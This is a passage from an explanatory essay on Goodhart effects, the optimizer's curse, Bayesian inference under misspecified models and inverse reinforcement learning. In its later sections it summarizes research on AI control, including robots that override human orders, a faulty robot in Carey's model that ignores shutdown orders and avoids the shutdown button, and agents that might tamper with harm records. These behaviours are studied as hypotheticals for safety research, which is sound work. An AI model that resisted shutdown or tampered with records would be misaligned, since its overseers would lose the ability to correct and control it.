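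The moves left out of the score took up only about 0.1 percent of that policy's time, too little to explain the fall. The policy had probably moved much further from the reference policy than the estimate of χ² showed. No reward's average can change by more than √χ² standard deviations, whatever its correlation with the proxy. The policy's published scores fit the formula with a χ² of about 2, which would allow a fall of at most 1.4 standard deviations.

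Liu and colleagues report a related weakness in the pandemic and diabetes environments. Their discriminator detected no moves there that the reference policy had never made, but they suspect it may have missed rare ones.

The choice of r also greatly affected true returns. In the tomato environment, the max-min policy beat the reference policy for values of r from 0.2 to 0.6 and did far worse than it for the other values. In traffic, the max-min policy beat the reference policy only at 0.3 and 0.4, out of values from 0.1 to 0.8. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when nothing is known about the correlation.

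A designer might instead estimate r by asking people to judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, but rare moves make this unreliable. If somebody checks 50 of the text generator's answers, there is a 36 percent chance that none is poor. In that case, the proxy and the true value appear to have a correlation of 1. With r = 1, the candidate set contains only the proxy, and the maximin policy gives the poor answer every time.

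## Why a correct prior would remove the Goodhart effect

Maximin and related methods suit decision makers who don't trust any particular set of probabilities. Someone who has the right probabilities can do better. She can calculate the expected error in each proxy score, subtract it, and choose the action with the highest corrected score. On average, that action is worth exactly what she estimated, however many actions she compared. This is a theorem, so critics of the approach dispute whether anyone can satisfy its premises.

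### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the head teacher tries several teaching programmes for a term each and adopts the one with the best result. Each result is the programme's true value plus an error that averages zero, but the best result is still too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this predictable disappointment the optimizer's curse.

A short proof compares the programme with the best result, c, with the programme that is truly best, b.

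1. The result for c is at least as high as the result for b.
2. The result for b equals b's true value on average, because the results played no part in singling b out.
3. The true value of b is at least as high as the true value of c.

So the result for c is, on average, at least as high as c's true value, and strictly higher if errors sometimes put another programme ahead of the best one.

If three programmes are all worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty such programmes, it averages about 2. The effect shrinks when the programmes' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction considers three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The best option then has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time, but the chosen option's estimate still exceeds its true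 value by an average of 0.54, rather than the 0.22 originally printed. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the average excess is 0.07.

### The argument and its premises

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about a true value and combine it with a prior. The *AISC team report*, from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, applies the same reasoning to an agent that observes a proxy for its true goal. Let U\*(a) be the true value of action a, and X the full list of proxy scores. The argument has three premises.

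1. The true values and the errors in the proxy come from the probability distribution that the agent believes in before it sees any scores. This is what it means for the prior to be correct.
2. The agent conditions exactly on the scores. For each action, it calculates the posterior mean m(a) = E[U\*(a) | X], the average true value given everything in X.
3. The agent chooses the action with the highest posterior mean, which we can call â.

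The choice of â depends only on X. Once the scores are known, learning which action the agent chose therefore adds no information about the errors, and

E[U\*(â) | X] = m(â).

Averaging both sides over all the lists of scores that could have occurred gives

E[U\*(â)] = E[m(â)].

The chosen action's estimate therefore equals its true value on average. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the raw proxy score, because that score is not the average true value given X. A very high score partly reflects a positive error.

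This derivation does not use the fact that â has the highest posterior mean. The equation holds for any way of choosing an action from the scores alone, so it still holds when the search is harder. The third premise is needed to show that no other rule based on the same scores can achieve a higher true value on average. For every list of scores, any such rule picks an action whose posterior mean is no higher than m(â).

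If the agent is unsure which candidate goal is right, its posterior mean is the average of the candidates, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The first premise then requires that the true goal is on the list and that the prior gives every goal the right probability. Maximin requires only that the true goal is on the list, but it guarantees a minimum score, whereas the Bayesian result gives the best achievable average.

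In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski accepts that if an agent's true goal comes from its stated distribution, maximizing the average over candidate goals is objectively the best strategy. He says this removes every kind of Goodhart effect, because the distribution already allows for extreme cases and adversaries. But he denies that a real agent can expect to meet that condition.

### A hundred programmes

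Suppose the head teacher has trial results for 100 programmes. The programmes' true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and so do the errors. The results then have a variance of 2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51, so the best result averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

To correct this result, she can use a standard formula that Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, derive. If the true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors have variance v, then

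posterior mean = result / (1 + v).

Here v = 1, so she should halve every result. She then predicts about 1.77 for the winning programme, which is its average true value. A head teacher who believes that the error variance is only 0.25 divides every result by 1.25 instead and predicts 2.84.

| Programmes compared | Average of the best result | Average true value of the winner, and the correct prediction | Prediction with an assumed error variance of 0.25 |
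|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.84 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.67 |

The disappointment from the wrong prior grows from 0.65 with ten programmes to 1.38 with a thousand, but with the correct prior it stays at zero. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a general formula for how much the raw result overstates the winner's value. In the head teacher's case, the formula reduces to κv/√(1 + v), where κ is the average highest value when one number is drawn from a standard bell curve for each programme. For 100 programmes, this also gives 1.77.

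A prediction from the correct prior can still be wrong in a particular case. A programme with a result of 3.55 has a posterior mean of 1.77 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.71. It has an even chance of being worth less than predicted and a 0.6 percent chance of being worse than the average programme. The winner also tends not to be the best programme. The best of the 100 is worth 2.51 on average, 0.73 more than the winner, but the trial results don't contain enough information to identify it reliably.

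### When the wrong prior changes the choice

In the table, the wrong error variance led only to disappointment. Dividing every result by the same number doesn't change their order, so both head teachers chose the same programme. The order can change when some results are more reliable than others.

Suppose programme A had a long trial with an error variance of 0.25, and programme B had a short one with an error variance of 4. A's result was 2 and B's was 3.

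| | Result | Error variance | Correct posterior mean | Posterior mean if both variances were 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

With the correct variances, the head teacher chooses A. If she assumes a variance of 0.25 for both, she chooses B and expects 2.4, but B is worth only 0.6 on average. That is 1.8 less than she expected and 1.0 less than A's average.

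She may not know which trials were unreliable. The *AISC team report* simulates a similar case, in which each action's error has its own standard deviation and the agent sees only the proxy score. A very high score then suggests that the action's error is large, so beyond a certain point, the average true value falls back towards the prior mean as the score rises.

In a simpler version, 90 percent of the trials have an error variance of 0.25 and the rest have a variance of 25, perhaps because somebody leaked the exam questions. The head teacher knows these proportions but can't tell which trials were affected.

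| Trial result | Chance that the trial was reliable | Correct posterior mean | Posterior mean if every trial were reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.77 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.45 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 79% | 1.60 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 57% | 1.42 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.41 | 3.2 |
| 6 | under 0.01% | 0.23 | 4.8 |

With the correct prior, the head teacher would choose a programme with a result of 2.5 over one with a result of 6. Someone who assumes every trial was reliable would choose the programme with the 6, expect 4.8 and get 0.23 on average. The head teacher chooses the lower result because the correct prior includes the possibility of unreliable trials, not because she prefers moderate scores in general.

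### What "on average" covers

The theorem averages over both the true values and the errors, so the agent's estimates can still be wrong on average for one fixed set of true values. In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are all worth 0. Over many repetitions of the experiment, an agent with the prior from the head teacher's example would halve the best result each time, expecting 0.42 on average but getting 0. Other sets of true values would give it pleasant surprises, and under a correct prior the surprises and disappointments balance out.

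Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, illustrate the distinction with product tests at an internet company. A Bayesian estimate of the effects needs no further correction for selection if the company tests many different changes and launches the successful ones, but it does need one if the company tests a single change many times and looks only at the successful tests.

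The agent must also use all the scores. The statistician Philip Dawid observed that, if someone conditions on all the data, her posterior for a quantity is the same whether she chose the quantity in advance or because of the data. Lu and Deng show what can go wrong when she conditions on only part of the data. In one of their examples, ten options have true values with a variance of 1, half of which comes from a component that all ten share. The error variance is 4. If the highest score is 3.25, dividing it by 5 gives an estimate of 0.65. Taking into account that it is the highest of ten lowers the estimate to 0.40. Dividing by 5 leaves out the information about the shared component in the other nine scores.

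In practice, the prior has to be estimated, but an estimated prior can still help. Mudd and colleagues checked 167 real experiments against repeat studies. Taking the original results at face value gave an average error of 1.28 thousandths. Combining them with one common prior reduced this to 1.12, and adjusting the prior for each experiment reduced it to 1.01. In simulations, the common prior did best when it was correct, but the adjustable version did better when the prior had the wrong mean or too few extreme values.

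Hu and Tang tested the theory on language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions, and adopted the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang measured the real gain on 600 other questions. They estimated a prior from separate pilot runs and used it to predict how much a newly adopted version's score on the small set would overstate its real gain. When the small set had 16 questions, the predicted overstatement for versions adopted in the first round was 9.0 percentage points, and the actual overstatement was 9.1. When it had 256 questions, the prediction was 1.3 points and the actual overstatement was 0.1.

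The errors on some tasks were larger than these averages suggest. On one task with 16 questions, the prediction was 7.0 and the actual figure was 12.9. The predictions also became less accurate in later rounds, when the models reused the same questions. The current version had already benefited from lucky scores on those questions, so it was harder for a new version to win by luck. Over whole runs, adopting only versions with a positive posterior mean did no better than adopting any version with a higher score. The theorem covers one decision with a known prior, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it shows that a reasonably good prior may not be enough to improve the final outcome.

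### From noisy scores to uncertain goals

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong applies the Bayesian argument to goals as well as to noisy measurements. He argues that if we properly account for all our uncertainty about what we want, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all" (quoted by Demski).

In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong describes an agent with a budget of 1,000 to divide among 1,005 variables. Each variable's value is the square root of what the agent spends on it, so returns diminish. People care about five variables that the agent can identify and 100 of the others, but the agent doesn't know which 100.

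If the designers use the average of the five known variables as a proxy, the agent spends 200 on each. This raises each to about 14.1 and leaves everything else at 0. The average across the 105 variables people care about is then 0.67.

Suppose the designers tell the agent everything they know, including that each of the other 1,000 variables has a one in ten chance of mattering. To maximize the expected average, the agent should spend in proportion to the square of each variable's probability of mattering. It spends about 67 on each known variable, raising it to 8.2. Although it still doesn't know which of the others matter, it spends about 0.67 on each, raising it to 0.82. The expected average across the 105 variables rises to 1.17.

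Armstrong then makes some of the unknown variables 40 times as hard to raise. The agent maximizing the average leaves these variables near zero, which could be disastrous if people need a little of everything they care about. He argues that designers who know people have this need should include it in the goal too, by having the agent maximize the lowest of the 105 variables instead of their average. If 40 of the variables are hard to raise, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, so the agent raises all 1,005 variables to the same level.

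The agent reached this maximin-like result by maximizing an average. The minimum describes what people want, and the average is over the agent's uncertainty about which variables they care about. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong uses this point to argue against taking the minimum across candidate goals. An agent that does so can give up any amount of value under one goal for a slight gain under the goal that scores lowest. He thinks anyone with a good reason to be this cautious can usually build that reason into the candidate goals or their probabilities, and then weigh the benefits of caution against its drawbacks.

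### When the best choice is to maximize the proxy

A correct prior does not necessarily make an agent cautious. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers an agent that knows its proxy differs from the true goal but has no idea in which direction. Let W be the difference, so that

U\*(π) = proxy(π) + W(π)

for every policy π. Suppose any pattern of differences is exactly as probable as its opposite. The positive and negative differences then cancel, the average of W(π) is zero, and

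E[U\*(π)] = proxy(π).

The agent therefore maximizes the proxy exactly as if it had no doubts about it. The best score was too high in the example of the 100 programmes because the prior was different. The errors there were symmetric around the true value, so a high score suggested a positive error. In Armstrong's case, they are symmetric around the proxy score, so even a very high score gives no reason to expect the true value to be lower.

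Suppose the head teacher knows that a mixed timetable is worth 5. Exam drill has a proxy score of 10, but its true value is equally likely to be 22 or −2. A Bayesian agent chooses exam drill because its average value is 10, even though half the time the school ends up with −2 when it could have had 5 for certain. Maximin would choose the mixed timetable. But if the probabilities and scores are right, exam drill is better by average true value, the only standard the Bayesian argument uses. Anyone who thinks the bad outcome is too bad for the chance of 22 to make up for it should score that outcome below −2.

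Armstrong points out that people who worry about Goodhart effects usually know more about the true goal than symmetric uncertainty would imply. He imagines a nail factory where the true goal is the number of nails and the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent that maximizes the proxy will fill the world with useless pieces of metal. If the uncertainty were symmetric, the opposite error would be just as probable, with a true goal of twice the number of straight pieces of metal minus the number of nails, which nobody would want.

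Designers can tell the agent that fully maximizing the proxy is worse than some default policy:

U\*(default) > U\*(proxy-maximizing policy).

Since U\* is the proxy plus W, this is equivalent to

W(default) − W(proxy-maximizing policy) > proxy(proxy-maximizing policy) − proxy(default).

The right-hand side can't be negative, because no policy has a higher proxy score than the proxy-maximizing policy. The condition therefore removes the symmetry. In the head teacher's case, if the mixed timetable is the default, exam drill must be worth −2 and the agent chooses the mixed timetable. The condition is also stronger for a more capable agent, because it can achieve a higher proxy score.

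One such fact may not help much. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the agent could find another policy with a high proxy score that the warning does not cover. For example, suppose the school could also buy an exam-coaching package with a proxy score of 9 and its own symmetric error. The agent learns nothing about the package from being told that exam drill is bad, so it chooses the package over the mixed timetable. Armstrong replied that one bit of information can't be expected to do much, and he proposed adding more.

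He has also described when single-minded maximization is the right policy. In one example, a robot earns 1 point per turn for standing on the correct square, which has a 50.1 percent chance of being the left one and a 49.9 percent chance of being the right one. The best policy is to stay on the left forever, because moving back and forth would waste turns between the squares. This may look like a Goodhart effect, since the robot ignores a goal almost as probable as the one it pursues. But before learning which goal was slightly more probable, even someone who wanted the robot on the right would have accepted a policy of pursuing the more probable one.

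This depends on each extra turn being worth as much as the last. Suppose the head teacher has 100 hours to divide between exam skills and lasting understanding, and there is a 60 percent chance that only exam skills matter and a 40 percent chance that only understanding does. She should spend all 100 hours on exam skills if value rises in proportion to the hours spent, but about 69 on exam skills and 31 on understanding if value rises with the square root of the hours. An agent that wrongly assumes constant returns will neglect the less probable goal even if its probabilities are correct.

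The scales of the goals matter for a similar reason. An average favours goals whose scores are easy to raise, so the agent may put most of its effort into a simple proxy with such a scale, even if that proxy is unlikely to be right. The true goal may also be more complicated than its rivals, and a prior that favours simple goals will then give it too little weight, or in the extreme case none. Armstrong accepts that a Goodhart effect will always remain if the agent's goals leave out a key variable.

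## What a learner concludes when no hypothesis is true

Bayes' rule works the same way whether or not any of the hypotheses is true. The posterior probabilities always add up to one, so evidence against one listed hypothesis raises the probability of the others, and a learner can become almost certain of one of them even if all of them are false.

As Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), under certain conditions the posterior gathers on a particular set of hypotheses as data accumulate. These are the hypotheses closest to the truth in *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

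D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)],

where P(y) is the true probability of outcome y and Q(y) is the probability that a hypothesis gives it. This is the relative entropy that Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues used as a penalty.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an informal argument that this measure decides the outcome. Each independent observation y multiplies the odds of hypothesis A against hypothesis B by A(y)/B(y). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and over many observations the average term approaches D(P‖B) − D(P‖A). If A is closer to the true distribution P, this average is positive and the odds in favour of A grow exponentially, even if neither hypothesis is true.

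Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.6, and starts with even odds. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the fair coin is 0.087 for 0.3 and 0.020 for 0.6, so the log odds move towards 0.6 by about 0.0668 per toss on average. Over 200 tosses this adds up to 13.35, which corresponds to odds of roughly 630,000 to 1 in favour of 0.6.

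| Heads in 200 tosses | Odds after the tosses |
|---|---|
| 86 | 66 to 1 for 0.3 |
| 93 | 98 to 1 for 0.6 |
| 100 | 630,000 to 1 for 0.6 |
| 107 | 4 billion to 1 for 0.6 |

Luck can still matter at this stage. The learner has about a 7 percent chance of favouring 0.3 after 200 tosses, but only a 0.04 percent chance after 1,000. In the typical case, she becomes almost certain that the coin favours heads, although 100 heads is well below the 120 that her hypothesis predicts. (A separate test of fit could expose this.)

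If she had given the true value of 0.5 a prior of only one in a million, it would have overtaken 0.6 after about 640 typical tosses, but with a prior of zero it never does.

### When the posterior does not settle

Berk's set may contain several hypotheses, and he gave an example in which the posterior never settles down within it. This can happen, for example, if a coin is fair but the learner's only hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6. Both are equally far from the truth, and each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of 0.6, while each tail does the same for 0.4. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of some 400 quadrillion to one. This lead is due to chance and will eventually reverse, so the learner keeps switching from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

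According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), the set contains a single hypothesis for a large class of well-behaved distributions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the convergence result to models that no finite list of numbers can describe, under extra conditions on the prior and the size of the model. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which putting prior weight near the closest hypothesis is not enough for convergence.

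*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) reports that convergence can fail even in simple regression problems. The models assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but the noise in the simulated data varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and more complicated models. This can happen because an average of several bad hypotheses may predict better than the best single one, just as an even mixture of heads probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 predicts a fair coin perfectly. The proposed remedy is to raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power below one, which makes the posterior respond less strongly to the data.

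### Close in prediction, wrong in practice

Even when the posterior settles on the closest hypothesis, that hypothesis may lead to worse decisions than one further from the truth, because divergence measures only how well a hypothesis predicts the data. Suppose a ticket costs 55 pence and pays £1 if the coin lands heads. A learner who believes the probability of heads is 0.6 values the ticket at 60 pence and buys it. It is worth 50 pence, so she loses 5 pence on average. A learner who believes the probability is 0.3 correctly declines it. If the ticket paid on tails instead, the first learner would make the better decision.

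The difference can be large when something rare matters a lot. Suppose that on any school day the bus has a 50 percent chance of being late, and there is a one in 1,000 chance of a gas leak. Model 1 has the correct probability for a late bus but a probability of one in a million for a leak. Model 2 has the correct probability for a leak but a probability of 60 percent for a late bus. The divergence is 0.006 for model 1 and 0.020 for model 2, so model 1 is closer to the truth.

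After 1,000 days with 500 late buses and one leak, the odds favour model 1 by about two million to one. If a leak costs £10,000, the true expected cost is £10 a day, but under model 1 it is one penny. A head teacher who trusts the posterior would not spend £1 a day to prevent leaks.

Two hypotheses can also fit the data equally well but recommend different actions. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, describes a worker whose career has stalled. She may have no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference. Or she may have some ability that her circumstances exactly cancel out, and a better job would raise her output. Both explanations fit perfectly, but her beliefs settle on the first because it only requires ability to be exactly zero, while the second requires both ability and circumstances to take particular values.

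Jin proves more generally that, with a continuous range of hypotheses and a smooth prior that rules none of them out, the posterior gives more weight to explanations that need fewer or less exact coincidences. The favoured explanation does not depend on the details of such a prior or on which action would be better for the worker. The model in this example is correctly specified, so the problem can arise even when the true hypothesis is included.

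A learner's actions can change which hypothesis best fits the data. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that beliefs then concentrate on the hypotheses that come close to the best fit for the mix of actions taken so far. Jin cites a 1991 result by Nyarko in which a learner switches between two actions forever, because the data from each action best fit a hypothesis under which the other action is better.

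### Misreading what people want

The same problem affects *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers a person's goals from her behaviour. The program needs a class of candidate reward functions and a *behaviour model*, which describes how a person with a given reward function would act. If the class is too small, the true reward is missing. If the behaviour model is wrong, the program may infer the wrong reward even when the true one is in the class.

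Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that outside very narrow settings nobody will ever have a completely accurate behaviour model, because building one would require solving many of the main problems of psychology and cognitive science. Standard models usually assume, for example, that people are indifferent to risk and discount the future at a constant rate, but many people do neither. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behaviour models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved.

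An earlier paper, Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), works out which mistakes are harmless. Let R\* be the person's true reward, g the way her behaviour really depends on it, and f the program's behaviour model. With unlimited data, the program learns a reward R for which f(R) = g(R\*). They call f *robust to misspecification with g* if four conditions hold:

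1. f and g differ.
2. Any behaviour that g can produce is also possible under f.
3. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
4. If f were correct, the program would learn a reward equivalent to the true one.

Two rewards can be equivalent by either of two standards. The weaker requires them to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

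They apply this definition to three common behaviour models. Under *optimality*, the person always acts optimally. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, she chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the most total reward she can expect after that action and β measures how reliably she chooses well. Under *maximal causal entropy*, she maximizes reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

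| Behaviour model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none |
| Boltzmann rationality | any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | a wrong β only |
| Maximal causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong weight on the bonus only |

The middle row gives the main positive result, but an example shows its limits. Suppose music practice is worth 10 to a pupil, sport 6 and time on her phone 2. She chooses music on 50 percent of afternoons, her phone on 40 percent because it is always to hand, and sport on 10 percent. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that music is best, but wrongly infers that her phone is worth more to her than sport. If the music room closes, the program will recommend her phone over sport.

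The main negative result concerns the discount factor, which determines how much less later rewards count, and the *dynamics*, which determine what each action leads to. If the program has either of these wrong, nearly every natural behaviour model fails even the weaker standard. (The result for discounting excludes environments where actions make no difference to what happens next.)

Suppose a pupil chooses a treat now as often as a school trip in two weeks. Each week of delay halves a reward's value to her, so the trip itself must be worth four treats. A program that assumes she discounts by 10 percent a week infers that the trip is worth about 1.2 treats. If it can later give her either the trip or two treats on the same day, it will choose the treats, which are worth half as much to her as the trip.

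Skalse and Abate find this result surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. But they require the learned reward to have exactly the right optimal policies, so a program with a slightly wrong discount factor may still learn a reward that is nearly right. Restricting the class of rewards, for example to weighted sums of known features, changes the positive results very little but can remove some negative ones. For instance, a wrong discount factor may do no harm if every reward function in the class rewards only a single step. All of this assumes the true reward is in the class.

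### Missing features and disobedient robots

In 2017, researchers used small models to study what happens when the true reward is missing from the learner's hypothesis class. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person who gives a robot one order at a time. The person knows the true reward, a weighted sum of features, but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates the weights from her orders, then takes whichever action is best under its estimate, even if she ordered a different one.

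If its model and prior are correct, this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, because it can correct the person's mistakes. It disobeys more as it learns, until it follows only correct orders. If the person never makes mistakes, a robot that knows this always obeys her.

Milli and colleagues tested a robot whose model had the wrong number of features. The simulation had ten possible actions and, in the standard case, ten features. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model and still did better than one that always obeyed.

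The head teacher's timetables show why missing features lead to disobedience. The mixed timetable scores 6 for exam skills and 5 for understanding, and the twelve-hour day scores 7 for each. The head teacher orders the mixed timetable because she also cares about health, which the robot's model leaves out. The twelve-hour day scores higher on both features, so if the robot assumes that she wants more of both, no weights make the mixed timetable the best choice. The robot therefore treats her order as a mistake, however often she repeats it. A robot with a health feature could explain the order and would have a reason to follow it.

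Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot ignores its prior and uses the weights that make the person's orders most probable, its actions do not depend on how error-prone it thinks the person is. A robot that uses the posterior average of the weights can act differently if it misjudges how error-prone the person is, although it does best when its model is correct.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies a different kind of error, in which the robot has the right features but may have the wrong sign in its reward function. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows its value. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has changed the minus to a plus.

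A faulty robot expects the risky path to be worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that path whatever it learns about θ. If θ is 1, the path is really worth −50. The person can order the robot to shut down, but the robot can only learn about θ from the order, so a faulty robot ignores it. This happens in 5 percent of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5. The other 95 percent can add at most 1.9, so the person would do better not to use the robot.

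If the designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can achieve an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe path and shutting down any robot that disobeys. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the shutdown order works if it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably fix this. In one of Carey's examples, a large reward makes even the working robots shut down. In another, the shutdown reward equals what the robot would expect to get by continuing, and even a trivial reward for avoiding the button makes a faulty robot avoid it. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

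Carey also shows that accurate prediction does not make a robot safe. Suppose a person always chooses the better of two actions, but the robot can't tell them apart and performs the worse one whenever it tries to copy her. Its predictions of her choices look perfect to it, yet it does harm every time it acts. It would therefore pass a check proposed by Milli and colleagues, in which the robot obeys for a trial period while testing how well its model fits the orders.

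Later theoretical work studies the conditions for obedience more generally. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this kind respects shutdown orders under four conditions, including that the person never asks for a shutdown unnecessarily and that the robot knows what the person has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers problems in which an agent has an off switch and can tamper with its own reward. It shows that no single reward function can make an agent that maximizes it meet five standard conditions for accepting correction in every such problem. It proposes instead giving the agent several separate rewards and ranking safety above the task.

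### The worst case over the surviving hypotheses

Some methods combine Bayesian learning with maximin. They use the data to discard implausible hypotheses, then optimize for the worst case among those that remain. As evidence accumulates, fewer hypotheses remain, so the agent can become less cautious without relying on any single one.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent of this kind. Its hypotheses are *world-models*, which predict the observations and rewards that follow each action. At each step, the agent collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds a chosen level β, such as 95 percent. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models. The agent also has a mentor, either a person or a known safe policy. It lets the mentor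 act if the mentor seems likely to do much better or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor for help falls towards zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before, such as a particular catastrophe. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

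1 − (1 − β) / (c · w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model, and c compares this prior with that of a pessimistic variant. The variant makes the same predictions as the true world-model until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, no data can distinguish the two models, so their relative probabilities stay the same. If β is high enough, the variant therefore remains among the models the agent considers, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or leaves the decision to the mentor.

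The designers don't have to describe the catastrophe, or even recognize it when it happens, as long as some program within the limits of the model class could detect it. But the guarantee may require extreme caution. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 99 percent guarantee requires β to be 0.99999. If w is zero, there is no guarantee at any β.

Cohen and Hutter say that assuming the true world-model is in the class becomes harmless if the class is large enough, for example if it contains roughly every world-model a computer could simulate. They concede that computing with such a class is intractable. They also suggest that a long initial period under the mentor's control could make the probability of the true model quite large before the agent takes over.

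The theorem covers only new events. If a school has already harmed its pupils' health by working them too hard, the theorem does not rule out the agent doing the same. The agent also maximizes the reward it observes, so it has no reason to avoid such harm if that reward leaves out health.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar reasoning to decide whether to block an action that an AI system proposes. Each hypothesis, called a theory in the paper, gives the action a probability of causing harm. The aim is to find an upper limit on that probability under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

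The first case assumes independent observations from an unchanging source. The system multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then picks the theory with the highest product. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than this theory predicts. The proof does not establish how many observations are enough.

Their other results allow the source of the data to change over time, as it does when an agent's own actions affect what it sees. These results depend on a limit to how misleading the data can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, p. This gives two bounds, each of which holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ:

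- The true probability of harm is at most the highest product of posterior and predicted harm, divided by δp.
- The true probability of harm is at most the highest one predicted by any theory in a set of plausible theories.

To build the set in the second bound, the system ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. The bound requires α to be less than δp.

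The first bound may be useless in practice. If δ is 0.05 and p is 0.01, the system must divide by 0.0005. A theory with a posterior of 0.1 that predicts a 2 percent chance of harm then gives an upper limit of 4, although no probability can exceed 1. The second bound can't exceed 1, but the set of plausible theories is much harder to compute.

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten features, and each feature either added to the arm's average payout or did not, so there were 1,024 possible combinations. The machine exploded if a payout was too high, which ended the game. The agent started by giving every combination equal probability and played up to 25 rounds in each of 10,000 games.

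The results for the second bound depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, the rule rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. With α close to 0, explosions were rare, but the rule blocked almost every action and the agent earned little. For intermediate values, the rule performed much like a simpler one that blocks actions according to the average predicted harm across all theories. When α was large, the rule based on the second bound usually underestimated the danger of arms with a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion. With a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem's 95 percent guarantee requires α below 0.00005. The true combination was always among the 1,024, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is missing.

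The data may also fail to distinguish the true goal from a proxy. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts recorded harm. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of accurate data favours the first. If the records become inaccurate, the data start to favour the second. A cautious enough system would keep both theories in its set until the records first become inaccurate. If the first theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, the system could try to avoid ever tampering with them.

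All these guarantees require the truth to have a positive prior probability. Bengio and colleagues note that when that prior is zero, the posterior from independent data concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as in Berk's result. The cautious theory then limits the harm that those theories predict, which may be less than the true harm.

The coin tickets show how data can remove the protection of maximin. Before any tosses, a learner who considers both 0.3 and 0.6 values a 55-pence ticket on heads at 30 pence in the worst case, so she declines it. After 200 typical tosses, the posterior probability of 0.3 is below two in a million. If she keeps just enough hypotheses to cover 95 percent of the posterior, only 0.6 remains. Her worst-case value for the ticket is then 60 pence, so she buys it and loses 5 pence on average.

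## Whether a correct specification can be had

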